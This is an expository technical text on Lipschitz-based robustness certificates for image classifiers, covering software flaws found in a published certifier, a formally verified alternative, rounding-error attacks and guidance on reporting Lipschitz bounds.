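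The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can almost disappear. Lai and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network trained with interval bound propagation, which limits the range of every unit. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.3% and its accuracy under attack is 35.4%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.1 points. However, its clean accuracy is only 48.9%. The large BRONet has 81.6% clean accuracy, but only 21.0% accuracy under attack at that radius.

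A small gap in percentage points doesn't necessarily mean that the bound on $L$ is tight. If nearly every image is robust far beyond the test radius, even a bound twice as large as $L$ may leave CRA close to the true value.

### How an attack refutes a certificate

One image is enough to refute a certificate. If the image's certified radius is 0.5 but a change of length 0.4 flips its class, the certificate is false. Either the bound on $L$ is too low or the software calculated the radius incorrectly.

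Lai and colleagues report higher accuracy under attack than certified accuracy, and regard this as a sign that their certificates are correct. It is only a partial check. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the attack turned correct answers into wrong ones on 5.0% of all test images, and comparing the two accuracies can't show whether any of those images were certified. A direct check is to attack the certified images within their certified radii and count the successes, which should be zero.

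Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) made this comparison for the software that Leino and others had published with GloRo, in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They built an MNIST network for which the software reported a CRA of 98.42% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images that the software had certified, so at most 13.2% of the 10,000 test images could have been robust.

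The cause was a small error in power iteration, which must rescale its vector to length 1 in every round. To avoid dividing by zero, the program divided by the vector's length plus $10^{-9}$. If a layer's weights are small, the length can be far below $10^{-9}$, so the rescaled vector is much too short and the estimated norm is too low. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, the program estimated a norm of $9.43\times10^{-6}$.

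Tobler and colleagues exploited the error with an ordinary trained network. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This kept the product of the two layers' norms the same, but the program increasingly underestimated the norm of the shrinking layer. Someone could publish such a network online with a false claim of robustness, and the standard software would confirm the claim.

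They found two more flaws in the same program:

- **Tied scores.** To find the strongest rival class, the program should leave out only the predicted class, but it left out every class with the same score. If all the scores are equal, no rival remains and the program certifies the prediction at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs by gradient descent for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to contain one.
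- **Weights near the limit of the number format.** For a network with weights of about $\pm10^{-38}$, rounding gave a Lipschitz bound of 0, so the program certified every prediction at every radius.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. Such a proof covers the program itself. A proof on paper would not have caught any of these errors, because it covers only the method.

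The certifier computes a bound $L_{ij}$ for each pair of classes by multiplying the norms of all the layers except the last by the length of the difference between rows $i$ and $j$ of the last weight matrix. It certifies a prediction $j$ at radius $\varepsilon$ only if $F_j-F_i>\varepsilon L_{ij}$ for every rival $i$.

Every calculation of a norm has to err upwards. The certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Exact fractions would soon become very long, so after each step the program cuts the matrix entries off at 16 decimal places. If $r$ is the number it divided by and $E$ is the matrix of the parts it cut off, then

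$$\|M_i\|_2\le\sqrt{r\,\big(\|M_{i+1}\|_2+\|E\|_2\big)} ,$$

which adds the lost parts back into the bound.

Square roots need the same care, so the program uses Heron's method, which replaces an estimate $s$ of $\sqrt x$ with the average of $s$ and $x/s$. Starting from 2, the next estimates of $\sqrt2$ are 1.5, 1.41667 and 1.414216, all too high. Stopping early therefore makes the certified radius smaller, but it remains valid.

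The table compares the verified certifier with the GloRo program on networks that Tobler and colleagues trained normally. The times are for computing the Lipschitz bounds on a laptop.

| Dataset | Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | CRA, verified | CRA, GloRo program | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
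| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The differences are tiny, so the flaws seem to have had little effect on normally trained networks. The flaws matter when someone chooses weights or inputs to exploit them. Tobler and colleagues consider the GloRo program good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

They also attacked the MNIST network with several methods, including PGD. At a radius of 0.3, the attacks left 97.46% of predictions unchanged, and the verifier certified 95.74%. Both percentages include wrong predictions that stay the same, so they measure stability rather than robust accuracy.

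The verified certifier currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its proof also assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. More importantly, the proof models the network with real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic.

### Rounding errors

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) shows that an attacker can exploit rounding even when the mathematics and the code are correct. For a linear classifier with score $w^\top x+b$, the exact radius is $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|$. If the computer rounds this value up, a change to the input that is larger than the exact radius but smaller than the computed one may alter the prediction.

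An ordinary attack is too coarse to find such a change. Jin and colleagues move the input straight towards the decision boundary by the computed radius, then try many neighbouring floating-point values. For ReLU networks, they compute the direction from the network's linear function at the current input and update that direction when the activation pattern changes.

Measuring the length of the change also involves rounding, so they used two standards of success. When they computed the length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. When they required a guaranteed upper bound on the length to be within the radius, the success rates were lower but still above zero.

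These success rates don't apply directly to Lipschitz networks, because a certificate that covers only half the distance to the boundary can tolerate an error in the thirteenth decimal place, while the exact radius of a linear classifier can't. But Jin and colleagues report exploitable rounding errors from $10^{-13}$ to $10^3$, depending on the data and the number of operations. They could still attack some radii after subtracting 0.1, so subtracting a fixed allowance from every radius is not a general solution.

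Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and always rounds them outwards. Suppose the margin lies between 0.4999 and 0.5001, and the bound on $L$ between 1 and 1.0002. The safe radius uses the smallest margin and the largest bound:

$$\frac{0.4999}{\sqrt2\times1.0002}\approx0.3534 .$$

A certificate for the deployed network also has to allow for rounding error in the network's scores. If each computed score is within $\eta$ of its exact value at every input in the ball, the computed margin may be wrong by up to $2\eta$ at the original image and another $2\eta$ at the changed one, so the certificate should use $M-4\eta$ in place of $M$. With $M=0.5$, $L=1$ and $\eta=0.001$, this reduces the radius from 0.354 to 0.351. Measuring $\eta$ at a few inputs isn't enough because, like $L$, it must be an upper bound that holds throughout the ball.

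### Reporting a Lipschitz constant

Readers can't tell whether a single number labelled "Lipschitz constant" can support a guarantee, so a useful report gives both an upper and a lower bound, with enough detail for someone else to check them. The table's example is the two-input network that Khromov and Singh trained on 45 points.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Input and output norms | Euclidean for both |
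| Region of inputs | The square from −5 to 5 in each direction |
| Upper bound and method | 389.1, product of the layers' constants |
| Best observed lower bound | 144.2, largest Jacobian norm found |
| Sample size and attack settings | One million points covering the square; no gradient search |
| Upper bound divided by lower bound | 2.7 |
| Lower bound as the search grows | 135.8 at the 45 training points, 144.2 after the dense search |

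The upper and lower bounds must use the same norms, and the points used to compute the lower bound must lie inside the region that the upper bound covers. For example, a pair of points outside a small ball can't test a local bound for that ball, however steeply the network's output changes between them. The report should also state the numerical precision and how the program ensured that it did not underestimate the norms.

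The reported attack settings should include the number of starting pairs, the number and size of the steps, and the quantity the attack was designed to increase. An attack designed to change the predicted class may stop as soon as it succeeds, without finding the pair of inputs between which the output changes most steeply.

The upper and lower bounds should be computed for the same set of trained weights. Khromov and Singh average many of their results over several training runs, which is reasonable for studying trends. But if the largest gradients in two runs are 10 and 30, the average of 20 is not a valid lower bound for the first network.

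The ratio limits how loose the upper bound can be. In the example, the upper bound of 389.1 is at most 2.7 times the true constant. A ratio below 1 means that at least one of the two numbers is wrong.

If the report gives CRA, it should also give clean accuracy, accuracy under attack at the same radius, and the number of certified images on which the attack succeeded. Guarantees and test results need separate columns. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* separates them for detectors that reject suspicious images. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every successful attack within the chosen radius, but the paper counts only 62% to 82% of them as certified. The other rejections relied on local estimates of the Lipschitz constant that were too low for the certificate.

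Plotting the best lower bound against the number of samples or search steps shows whether more searching still raises the bound. In Khromov and Singh's ResNet18 measurements, the largest Jacobian norm rose by 12% between 200,000 images and the full training set, so the curve had not levelled off. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because the search may have missed a narrow steep region. Repeating the search with new starting points and a different method is a better test than running the same search for longer.
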